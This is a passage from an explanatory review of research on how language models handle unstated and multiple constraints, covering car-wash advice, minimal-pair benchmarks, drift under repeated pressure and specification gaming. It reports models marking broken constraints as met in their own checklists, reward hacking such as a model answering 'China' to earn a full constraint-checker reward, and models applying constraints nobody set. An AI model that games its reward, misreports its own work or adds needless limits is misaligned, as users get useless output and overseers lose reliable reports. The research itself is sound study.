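Some of the right answers are just as odd. Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose driving in four of its ten tries, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right in all ten tries, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in four. The small model may have taken into account that the car has to be there, or it may just tend to recommend driving, and a test with only this question can't distinguish the two.

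### Why the car's presence is a defining constraint

Someone who takes the advice to walk arrives at the car wash without the car. The saved fuel and fresh air don't help get it washed, so the advice fails the residual-use test completely. The request doesn't state the constraint, so there are no words to remove for the deletion test, but the errand can be changed instead. If the person is going to buy a gift card, walking becomes the better answer, so the constraint comes from the purpose of the trip.

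People leave this constraint unstated because it follows from the purpose of the request and common knowledge, unlike the country missing from a question about unemployment insurance.

The trip also depends on other unstated conditions, such as the car starting, the road being open, and the car wash still being in business. A good answer can omit most of these because they are very likely to hold. The car's presence at the car wash matters because only driving satisfies it. Jo connects the question to the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969: a reasoning system has no general method for working out which of countless unstated facts are relevant.

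### How distance competes with the constraint

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly a short distance pulls against the constraint. They took seven open models from Alibaba and OpenAI and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score means that the model favours walking, and at a score of 2.2, "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive". When the car wash was 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question, with average scores between 2.2 and 13.8. Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving, with an average of −2.4. Questions about driving to fill the tank or replace a flat tyre gave similar results.

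The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop, where the answer really does depend on the distance. If the constraint governed the decision, the score for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance. Instead it fell gradually as the distance grew, much as the score for coffee did. The two curves had a correlation of at least 0.80 in every model, and to a fair approximation

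*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + δ

where *d* is the distance and δ is a negative number that varies between models but much less with distance. The constraint shifts the whole curve towards driving without flattening it.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Average shift (δ) | Shortest tested distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
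| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The constraint has its largest effect on Qwen3-4B, which still answers incorrectly because its bias toward walking is so strong at short distances. GPT-OSS-120B shows one of the smaller effects but answers correctly, because its bias toward walking is slight even for coffee 10 metres away. Its correct answer is therefore weak evidence that it took the car into account. Semantic pressure similarly works against a ban on a word.

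"Roughly constant" describes the shift only loosely. In Qwen3-4B, the gap between the curves averages 10.1 but is 13.9 at 10 metres. Any two curves that fall with distance will also correlate to some extent, whatever the cause. But the main finding requires only that the car-wash curve isn't flat, and it wasn't flat in any of the seven models.

A constraint can lead a model to the right answer by shifting its score without fully determining it. Li and colleagues varied the distance over which someone had to carry a heavy purchase home, and the constraint shifted the scores enough that four of the six models tested chose correctly at every distance.

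### Other hidden constraints

Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts about everyday decisions to see how widespread the problem is. Of these, 142 are basic questions with a hidden constraint. Fourteen models answered each question ten times, and a language model graded the answers.

| Kind of constraint | Example of a failure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: something has to be at the destination | Walking to the car wash | 61.5% |
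| Procedure: a step or a time window has to fit | Going to a shop that is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the place has to offer the service | Going to a petrol station for a tyre repair | 83.9% |
| Capability: the method has to be able to do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: a precondition has to hold | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Presence questions were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1% of them right, but GPT-5.4 got 60.6% and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that favoured driving in the distance test, got only 31.7%, and in Wunderlich's test it chose driving in one of ten tries. Both results support the view that its success in the distance test didn't come from taking the car into account.

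The tempting detail may explain part of the gap between the kinds. All the presence questions involved either a short distance or a quick option, and short distances were the hardest temptation overall. Accuracy also fell as the detail became more tempting. On 19 scenarios with three versions each, it averaged 84.3% when the detail was weakest, 76.1% at medium strength and 70.0% when it was strongest (such as a car wash "literally 50 meters" away).

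The 500 prompts also include versions with the constraint removed, such as going to the car wash for a gift card. Accuracy fell to 73.9% on these, which suggests that models sometimes choose the cautious option even when they don't need to. But the comparison is unreliable because the two versions often differed in much more than the constraint, and their lengths differed by about ten words on average.

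### Pairs that differ in one fact

Li and colleagues therefore built a more careful test of 100 minimal pairs, called CORE-100. In one pair, the object to be moved is a couch in one version and a lamp in the other. Changing that one word reverses the best answer because a couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp isn't. Five people judged each version without seeing the other, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the answer to each version. In July 2026, ten models answered every question seven times by choosing between two labelled options.

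Two probabilities describe how a model does on the pairs:

- *p*A is how often it chooses the option that the constraint requires when the constraint applies.
- *p*R is how often it chooses that same option when the constraint is absent.

The *selectivity* of the model is the difference between them, and the balanced score puts selectivity on the scale of an ordinary accuracy score:

*S* = *p*A − *p*R

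balanced score = (1 + *S*) / 2

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the required option every time the constraint applied, so its *p*A is 1.00. It also chose that option 18% of the time when the constraint was absent, so its *p*R is 0.18. Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced score is 1.82 / 2 = 0.91.

A model that answered "drive" to every question about walking or driving would get 100% on an ordinary test, which contains only questions where the constraint applies and so measures *p*A alone. On the pairs, its *p*A and *p*R would both be 1, so its selectivity would be 0 and its balanced score 0.5, the same as for a model that flips a coin.

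| | *p*A | *p*R | Selectivity | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the ordinary measure but fourth on the balanced score. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which pairs to keep.

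The pairs also show that some of the failures happen because the constraint is unstated. Stating it in an added clause raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, such as one about the colour of the couch, made almost no difference.

### Applying a constraint that is absent

Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card is the opposite error to walking to the car wash. Every one of the ten models applied absent constraints more often than it missed real ones. On average they applied an absent constraint in about 22% of trials and missed a real one in about 6%. This is why ordinary tests flatter all ten models. The amount by which they do so is

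*p*A − (1 + *S*) / 2 = (*p*R − (1 − *p*A)) / 2

or half the difference between the two error rates. For Claude Opus 4.6 that is (0.18 − 0) / 2 = 0.09.

The mix of questions explains part of the imbalance. Only 16 of the 100 pairs involve presence. On those, the models missed the constraint 27% of the time and applied it needlessly 19% of the time, so missing the constraint is still the more common error on car-wash questions. On the other four kinds, they missed the constraint at most 8% of the time but applied it needlessly 21% to 28% of the time. The two errors would be equally common overall only if presence constraints made up about 70% of the pairs.

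Another likely reason is that the cautious option usually works. Someone who drives to the car wash for a gift card still gets it. A model that tends to recommend driving will rarely give advice that fails outright, and people who compare its responses during training may not mind if the advice is slightly wasteful. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Selectivity gives equal weight to missing a real constraint and applying an absent one, but by the residual-use test only a missed constraint makes the advice useless. DeepSeek R1 missed 3.6% of real constraints and applied 12.1% of absent ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed none and applied 18.4%. DeepSeek R1 has the higher selectivity, but Claude Opus 4.6 gives better advice if missing a constraint is more than about 1.75 times as bad as applying one needlessly. In the car wash case, missing the constraint is surely much worse.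 Needless constraints can be expensive too, as when someone hires a van to move a lamp, so a test should report both error rates.

Graders can make the same mistake as the models. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 responses whose correctness they already knew. When its instructions described the constraint from the original version of each scenario, it marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to versions without that constraint. When its instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 correctly. Describing the defining constraint to a grader is useful when the constraint applies, but the grader may also enforce it when it doesn't.

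### Noticing the constraint without using it

A model that recommends walking to a car wash may still have the relevant knowledge. After a wrong answer, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how the car would get washed if its owner was walking. The model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 trials without special instructions. Jo acknowledges that the question is a strong hint, but it couldn't help a model that didn't know the car has to be at the car wash.

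Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for knowledge of the constraint inside two small open models. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state just before it answered, to tell whether the constraint applied in that version of the scenario. On scenarios not used in training, the classifier was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. The classifier might have been detecting other differences between the versions, so the researchers also tried activation patching, described earlier, copying in the internal state from a run in which the prompt stated the constraint.

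This raised the log-odds of the correct answer from 1.4 to 7.8 in Qwen3-14B and barely affected the constraint-absent questions, but it had no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen3-14B can therefore use the information once it is strong enough. The GPT-OSS-20B result could mean either that the information was in the wrong place or that the classifier had found something else.

Larger models also notice problems and then carry on. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that depend on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling an electric car with petrol. The requests contain an average of six numbers, such as prices or distances, that invite calculation. A response passed only if it pointed out the impossibility and didn't then make a plan. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but complied anyway in 44.0% of its responses. When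 the researchers took such cases from four models and asked only about the underlying fact, more than 90% of the new responses were right.

The best score was 54.8%, from Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%. Both models came out in April 2026 and have since been replaced. These scores don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept requests that had made strong models fail, and used these two models in the selection. The scores also depend on what counts as a failure. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first on the minimal pairs but scored only 14.4% here, where a response that mentions the problem and then helps anyway gets no credit.

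### Prompts that seem to fix it

If a model has the knowledge but doesn't use it, better instructions might help. Jo tested this by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question, with a distance of 100 metres, 20 times under each set of instructions.

| Instructions | Said to drive |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user, including that the car is in the driveway | 30% |
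| Adviser, plus the STAR method | 85% |
| Adviser, plus the STAR method and the facts | 95% |
| All of these, plus further background | 100% |

STAR stands for Situation, Task, Action, Result, a format for answering job interview questions. The prompt made the model fill in each part in order. Jo attributes the improvement to the Task step. In all 17 successful trials with STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the *car* to the car wash, and in the three failures it described it in terms of the person. Once the text contains "get your car to the car wash", the words that follow are much more likely to recommend driving.

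The facts about the driveway helped much less. They included the car's location, which was the missing information, but the model still gave the wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials.

A follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the same short STAR prompt on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model was right in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a repeat. But when Jo put the STAR instructions inside a real interview-coaching product's prompt, which is more than 60 lines long, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

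Jo's explanation is that instructions in the long prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", push the model to state its conclusion before reasoning. In one manual test, the response opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, stated that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

This can't be the full explanation. In the condition where every answer was wrong, Jo's scoring program found no mention of the constraint in any response, so the model wasn't starting hastily and then reasoning correctly. The long prompt also asked for most answers to be 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning. The follow-up didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so it doesn't show how much of the 100% came from the STAR method and how much from the newer model.

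Both of Jo's studies also use a single question whose answer is always "drive", so a prompt could get a perfect score by making the model always favour driving. Wu and colleagues also found that short warnings in the prompt greatly improved results, but they tested the warnings only on impossible requests.

Li and colleagues checked for this by testing four models on the minimal pairs with three prompts, which told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Selectivity clearly improved in only one of the 12 combinations, when breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's by 0.04. Listing conditions left GPT-5.4's accuracy almost unchanged when the constraint applied, but the model applied absent constraints 5 percentage points more often. In a fourth test, which told models to imagine that the most obvious resource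 or place was unavailable, DeepSeek R1's selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its *p*A hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have detected the drop.

An overall score can also rise while performance on hidden constraints falls. On the earlier set of 500 prompts, listing conditions raised the share of questions that Llama 4 Scout got right in all ten tries from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on the questions with a hidden constraint, which the prompt was supposed to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The improvement came from the questions without a hidden constraint.

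The choice of grader may also have affected earlier results. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* reported that similar prompts cut accuracy on constraint-absent questions by around 40 percentage points. When Li and colleagues used a program instead of an LLM judge to read the models' choices, the three main prompts cut accuracy by at most 5 points. A judge that enforced constraints absent from the questions could explain much of the difference, but the questions also changed between the studies.

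The results on the pairs don't rule out that Jo's prompt works. Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't improve when the constraint applied, because it was already right every time. GPT-5.4 chose correctly on only 47% of presence questions, yet none of the prompts helped it. But the test required the choice on the first line of the response, so a model that doesn't reason privately beforehand had to choose before listing anything, the order Jo blames for the failures. DeepSeek R1, the one model that clearly improved, does reason first, but so does GPT-OSS-120B, which got worse when prompted to break down the goal. Running the STAR prompt on the same pairs, with the choice on the last line, would show whether it makes models more selective or just more inclined to drive.

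## Many constraints and long conversations

The interview-coaching prompt in Jo's follow-up study gave the model many instructions at once. The chances of meeting each one multiply, as they do for the ingredients of the ribs recipe. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time and failures are independent, it meets all of five constraints 59% of the time and all of ten 35% of the time.

How often a model meets every constraint depends heavily on whether its failures are independent. If a model meets each of five constraints 90% of the time and always breaks either all of them or none, it meets all five 90% of the time. If it never breaks two at once, it meets all five only 50% of the time, and it never meets all of them when there are ten.

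### Adding constraints to one request

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which the user adds constraints along the way and the final response must satisfy all of them. On 1,245 tasks, programs checked formal constraints, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. The models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. With three constraints, most models' pass rates fell to about a third of their single-constraint rates, whether those were as low as 16% or as high as 41%. Only the two Gemini models did better, keeping about half.

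Another 1,471 tasks used broader requirements, such as keeping to a persona or staying within a scope, and LLM judges checked most of them. Models met 90.6% of these requirements but passed only 53.0% to 76.5% of the tasks, because tasks had 6.8 requirements on average.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, went up to 12 constraints per request, with 15 models and 36 types of constraint that a program can check. The share of constraints that the models met fell gradually as the number of constraints *k* rose:

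share met ≈ 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

The share of requests where the models met every constraint fell much faster. With eight constraints, the models met 41% of them on average but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. The chance of meeting every constraint dropped below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

These results are bad, but they are better than the arithmetic predicts.

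| Test | Constraints | Met individually | All met, if failures were independent | All met, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, formal | 3 | 33–40% | 4–6% | 12.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, broader | 6.8 on average | 90.6% | 51% | 53.0–76.5%, depending on the model |
| Vasileva | 8 | 41% | Under 0.1% | 5.7% |

Averaging over models explains part of the gap. Suppose one model meets 80% of constraints and another meets 10%. Their average is 45%, which suggests a pass rate of 9% (0.45³) on requests with three constraints. Yet their average pass rate on those requests would be 26%, almost entirely because of the better model. Xu and colleagues also kept a task only if a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight tries, which removed the hardest combinations.

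Some failures also occur together for mechanical reasons. A response with the wrong number of sentences breaks every constraint that depends on the sentence count, and a refusal breaks most constraints at once. Vasileva found that, apart from cases like these, failures within a single model were nearly independent. The average correlation between pairs of constraints was 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

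Failures were much less independent across repeated attempts, because models tended to fail the same requests each time. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have risen by up to 51 to 54 percentage points, depending on the model, but the largest actual gains were 22 to 24 points.

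Both studies use all-or-nothing scoring, but an on-topic violation depends only on the defining constraint. Extra constraints can make a model more likely to break that one too. By Vasileva's formula, adding seven other constraints raises an average constraint's failure rate from 28% to 59%. If "gluten-free" behaves like an average constraint, a baker who also asks for numbered steps, weights in grams and a word limit is more likely to get a recipe that contains wheat. Xu and colleagues found no such increase in failures between one constraint and three, although their task filtering may have hidden it.

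### Which constraint gives way

Models keep following some constraints much more reliably than others when they have more to do at once. In Vasileva's test, compliance fell twice as fast for constraints on structure and order as for constraints on wording. A ban on one particular word was among the most robust constraints. Models obeyed it 98% of the time when it was the only constraint, and about nine-tenths as often when there were eight or more. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found a similar pattern when models had to solve a problem and follow an instruction at the same time. Compliance fell by as much as 50% for instructions that apply at the end of a response, such as a required closing phrase, but stayed at or near 100% for bans on commas or particular words.

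This looks much better than the 44% violation rate that Rana found for strongly expected words, probably because an essay on renewable energy can easily do without an arbitrary word. Leaving wheat flour out of a bread recipe is closer to Rana's case.

Vasileva also wrote 444 requests that no response could fully satisfy. Some ban a letter and require words that contain it, such as "telephone" in a text without the letter "e". The models included the required words in 73% to 100% of cases, depending on the version, and avoided the letter in 0% to 7%. When a request banned digits but required numbers, the models obeyed the ban 84% to 91% of the time and almost never met the requirement. When many constraints competed, the models most often missed exact counts, such as a fixed number of words.

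The models mostly seem to have followed the constraints that were easiest to satisfy. When given only one constraint, they included required words 98% of the time but avoided a banned letter only 47% of the time. Order can matter too, since *ConInstruct* (2025) found that models are more likely to satisfy the later of two conflicting constraints.

These tests can't show directly whether models drop the constraint users care about most, because the constraints are mostly about form and nobody rated their importance. But how easy a constraint is to meet and where it appears have little to do with why someone made the request, so there is no reason to expect models to favor the defining constraint. They may even be more likely to drop it when it is demanding. For example, "gluten-free" has to hold for every ingredient, while a request for numbered steps takes one decision about layout.

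### Pressure to improve a proposal

A user can also wear down a constraint without ever withdrawing it, by repeatedly asking for improvements. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, built a benchmark called DriftBench to study this. It has 38 research briefs from 24 fields. Each brief states an objective, five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget cap or a minimum sample size, and three to five banned moves. Seven models wrote proposals under four conditions, for a total of 2,116 runs:

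- *Single request*: the model writes one proposal.
- *Neutral*: over six turns, the user mostly just writes "Continue."
- *Pressure*: over six turns, the user asks for a more novel idea, a stronger design, one more component and a tighter causal story, then for a final proposal.
- *Pressure with checkpoints*: the same requests, with prompts to reflect on the brief after the second and fourth turns.

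In every condition, the instructions told the model to refuse any change that would break a hard constraint.

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof took a copy of the conversation and asked the model to restate the objective, constraints and banned moves. The last restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, and nearly all the errors came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers often hit a length limit. When Kruthof reran those with a higher limit, they were 100% accurate.

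An LLM judge then scored how well each final proposal respected the constraints, from 0 to 4. A score of 4 means that the proposal fully respects all of them, 3 means that it stretches one or handles it ambiguously, and 2 means that it clearly violates one. Kruthof calls a run "knows but violates" if the model restated at least 80% of the brief correctly and its proposal scored below 4. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the pressure runs:

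| Model | Knows but violates, Opus judge | Knows but violates, GPT judge | With checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 92.1% |

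(The last column uses the Opus judge, except for Sonnet 4.6, where it uses the GPT judge.)

The rates range from 7.9% to 93.4% under one judge and from 42.1% to 98.7% under the other, yet the judges' scores differ by only about half a point on average. The cut-off magnifies that difference. About 85% of the pressure scores are a 3 or a 4, on either side of the line between failing and passing, so a slightly stricter judge fails many more runs. GPT-5.4's own proposals show this exactly, because neither judge gave any of them less than 3. If a share *v* of the runs score 3 and the rest score 4, the average is

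3*v* + 4(1 − *v*) = 4 − *v*

The Opus judge gave these runs an average of 3.92, so *v* is about 8%. The GPT judge gave them an average of 3.58, so *v* is about 42%. The 0.34-point difference between the judges' averages therefore changes *v* by 34 percentage points.

The judges agree much more closely on the effect of pressure. Compared with a single request, pressure lowered the average score by 0.32 points under the Opus judge and 0.34 under the GPT judge. The headline rates don't measure that effect, because many proposals fail without pressure. In the scores Kruthof first published, 33.2% of single-request proposals fell below 4, compared with 53.2% under pressure. For GPT-5.4, pressure made practically no difference under either judge, so even its 42.1% rate reflects how strictly the judge scores an ordinary proposal.

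Most of these failures are also mild. The Opus judge gave 91.1% of the "knows but violates" runs a score of 3, which means the proposal stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it. Someone could still use many of those proposals, so the rates in the table are a poor measure of how often a proposal breaks its defining constraint.

Human ratings give a better idea of outright violations. Four people, including Kruthof, rated 109 proposals without knowing which model or condition had produced them.

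| Condition | Proposals | With at least one violated constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Single request | 26 | 7.7% |
| Neutral | 14 | 21.4% |
| Pressure | 41 | 36.6% |
| Pressure with checkpoints | 28 | 35.7% |

The groups are small, and some raters were far stricter than others, but the rise under pressure is large. The raters also found violations that an LLM judge missed. Of the 486 constraints that both assessed one by one, the raters marked 27 as violated and the judge marked none.

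One possible reason is that the judge also read the checklist that the models had to add at the end of each proposal, which Kruthof hid from the raters. Those checklists were nearly useless for finding problems. In the proposals from five of the models, a judge found 282 cases of a stretched or violated constraint. The checklist mentioned the constraint in 229 of them, marked it as met in 223, and never flagged a problem. A user would need an external check, which a later section covers, to find the failure.

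In one run, the brief asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a study of vaccine hesitancy and measles that excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. The model's first proposal set the limit at 1,000, and every later checklist repeated the error and marked the constraint as satisfied. When asked to restate the brief after the fifth turn, the model gave the correct figure. The Opus judge scored the final proposal 3, although Opus called the wrong population limit a clear violation when it checked the constraints one at a time.

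A researcher could fix that proposal by changing one number, so by the residual-use test the error isn't very serious. A plan that needs twice the available money is much harder to fix. Under pressure, models also broke or stretched limits on money and other resources more often than any other type of constraint, in 25.7% of checks, compared with 3.6% for prohibitions. The briefs contain only seven such limits, so the figure is rough, but it makes sense that repeated requests to add components would strain a budget.

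### Whether forgetting explains the decline

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a conversation in which the user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product above $50. Eight turns later, the model recommended $349 headphones. Saying that it forgot the instruction could mean that the instruction was no longer in its *context window*, the stretch of text it can process at once, or that the instruction was still there but had less influence on the output.

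DriftBench rules out a lost instruction, since its longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's window. The accurate restatements show that the models could find the brief when asked, but not that they used it while writing. The checkpoints test that more directly. If the models had merely lost track of the brief, going back over it should have fixed the problem. It helped Qwen3-235B clearly and Sonnet 4.6 somewhat, but did little or nothing for Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemini models. (The benefit for Sonnet may be larger than the table suggests, because a length limit cut off many of its proposals. Among the complete ones, the rate fell from 100% to 55%.)

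*StateWise* (2026) gives further evidence that remembering constraints isn't enough. It trained small models to track which constraints were in force as users added and withdrew them. The models learned this almost perfectly but didn't get better at dropping withdrawn constraints. In versions based on Llama 3.1 8B, the training roughly doubled how often the model kept following them.

Models can still become less likely to follow an instruction as a conversation grows. The best evidence comes from *SEQUOR*, which has 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns when models had one constraint to follow throughout, and by 38% when they had three. It fell by 63% when the user started with one constraint and added two more, but much of that drop comes from comparing accuracy on one constraint at the start with accuracy on three at the end.

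Some of the 11 models may have lost the earliest instructions from their context windows in those conversations. That can't explain the 27% drop in accuracy in another set of conversations, where the user kept adding and replacing constraints, so every active one was at most 15 turns old. When the user replaced a constraint, accuracy returned to about its starting level and then fell again, often faster than before. So the models could still follow a new instruction late in a conversation, but they followed it less reliably as the conversation continued.

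Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that this kind of decline levels off. They measured how far a model's word probabilities *q* were from those of GPT-4.1, *p*, given the same conversation:

*D* = Σ *q*(*y*) log(*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*))

*D* is zero when the two models give every possible continuation *y* the same probability. In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a chattier style and personal anecdotes. Over eight turns, *D* fluctuated around a fairly stable level instead of growing.

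To explain this, Dongre and colleagues propose a force that pulls a model back after it drifts. They fitted the change in *D* from one turn to the next as *a* + *bD* and took a negative *b* as a sign of such a force. But *b* would also be about −1 if *D* varied at random around a constant, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one. For Llama 3.1 70B, *b* was −1.05, so the results support a stable level over eight turns but not a restoring force. The models are also old, and *D* measures similarity to GPT-4.1 rather than whether the output keeps its constraints.

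Reminders had modest effects in the same study. When models played customers with fixed goals, restating the goal twice lowered *D* by 6% to 12%. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated stable level from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model.

Xu and colleagues found no decline in conversations of four to ten turns. Models met constraints from the opening message as often as those from the last one. The difference from *SEQUOR* may be due to the shorter conversations or to the study design. Xu and colleagues supplied all the earlier replies and had each model write only the last one, while in *SEQUOR* each model continued from its own replies. A model that breaks a constraint in one of its own replies may copy the mistake in later ones. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits the measles proposal, where the wrong population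 limit appeared in the first reply and stayed to the end.

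## How the failure differs from specification gaming

In Kruthof's test, the models nearly always marked broken constraints as met in their own checklists. A developer who graded the proposals by those checklists would have rewarded the models for breaking the brief. The result would look much like specification gaming.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, a simulated robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

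| | Specification gaming | On-topic violation |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Flipping the red block | A wheat loaf for "gluten-free bread" |
| Literal objective or request | Met | Broken |
| Purpose | Missed | Missed |
| Why the result looks good | The measured quantity is high | The topic is right |
| Usual remedy | Rewrite the objective | Enforce the request as written |

The last row is the main practical difference. The robot's designers needed a better description of stacking, whereas the baker's request was already clear.

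Unstated constraints don't fit the table as neatly. Advice to walk to the car wash resembles specification gaming because it answers the literal question but defeats its purpose. But Krakovna and colleagues describe systems that found an unintended way to score well, while the distance experiments suggest a simpler cause: models favour walking when the distance is short.

### When one output is both

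The table assumes a single specification, but a model trained on rewards answers to two: the user's request and whatever the grader checks. An output can break the first and satisfy the second. The argument that this makes some on-topic violations a form of gaming runs as follows:

1. Training on a reward makes high-scoring outputs more likely.
2. Some graders reward resemblance to a good answer and don't reliably check the defining constraint.
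3. With such a grader, an output that breaks the constraint can score higher than one that keeps it.
4. Training then makes the violation more likely.
5. The resulting output breaks the user's specification and satisfies the grader's, so it is both an on-topic violation and specification gaming.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, with human evaluators judging its success through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators rewarded the hand even though it had not done the one thing the task required.

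The first premise just describes how this kind of training works. The second has good support, since LLM judges often miss broken constraints. For example, *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on whether a document met one particular requirement. Gemma-4-31B accepted 68 of the 78 cases that people had marked as failures when it saw the full request and the full document, and 45 when it saw only the passage that the requirement applied to.

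The third premise requires both a grader that misses the broken constraint and a failing output that is better in some way the grader does detect. If a rice-flour recipe and a wheat recipe are otherwise equally good, a grader that misses the gluten gives them the same mark, and training doesn't favour wheat. Suppose instead that the wheat recipe is one point better on a ten-point scale because the model was trained on more recipes like it, and that the grader deducts five points when it detects the wheat. The wheat recipe then scores higher on average if the grader detects the wheat less than 20% of the time. Gemma-4-31B detected 13% of failures when given the whole document and 42% when given only the relevant passage, so in this example it would favour the wheat recipe at the first rate but not at the second.

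There is less evidence for the fourth premise. Goldstein and colleagues used the same judge, reading one passage at a time, as part of a training reward. Given the judge's error rate, that training almost certainly rewarded some outputs that broke a requirement. The 78 failures came from a deliberately balanced sample, so they don't show how often this happened. The researchers also didn't measure whether violations the judge missed became more common. The robot hand shows that the whole chain can occur, but this evidence doesn't show that the chain explains wheat flour in a gluten-free recipe.

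Many on-topic violations also have explanations that don't involve a grader. For example, the model may default to a common recipe or lack information about what soy sauce contains.

### Keeping the constraint and losing the task

The clearest evidence about training rewards concerns the opposite error, in which the output keeps the constraint and neglects the task. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, use a formula that helps to explain how the two errors are related. In the notation used earlier, with topic *t*, constraint *c* and output *y*,

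*p*(*y* | *t*, *c*) ∝ *p*(*c* | *t*, *y*) × *p*(*y* | *t*)

The left side is how likely *y* is as a response to the whole request. The first factor on the right is the probability that *y* meets the constraint, and the second is how likely *y* would be as a response if the request had no constraint. A wheat recipe scores very high on the second factor but fails the first. A program that checks constraints measures only the first, so it can give a perfect score to a response that barely addresses the request.

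Goldstein and colleagues observed specification gaming when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a public set of prompts with constraints that a program can check. The reward was 1 if the response met every constraint and close to 0 otherwise. The median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, and to 18 after 390. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the 1911–1912 revolution in China, with no word used more than four times. The model's entire response was "China", which earned the full reward.

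The model's score rose from 27.0% to 43.0% on IFBench, which scores only such constraints, but fell from 39.2% to 37.4% on AdvancedIF, a test with criteria written by experts.

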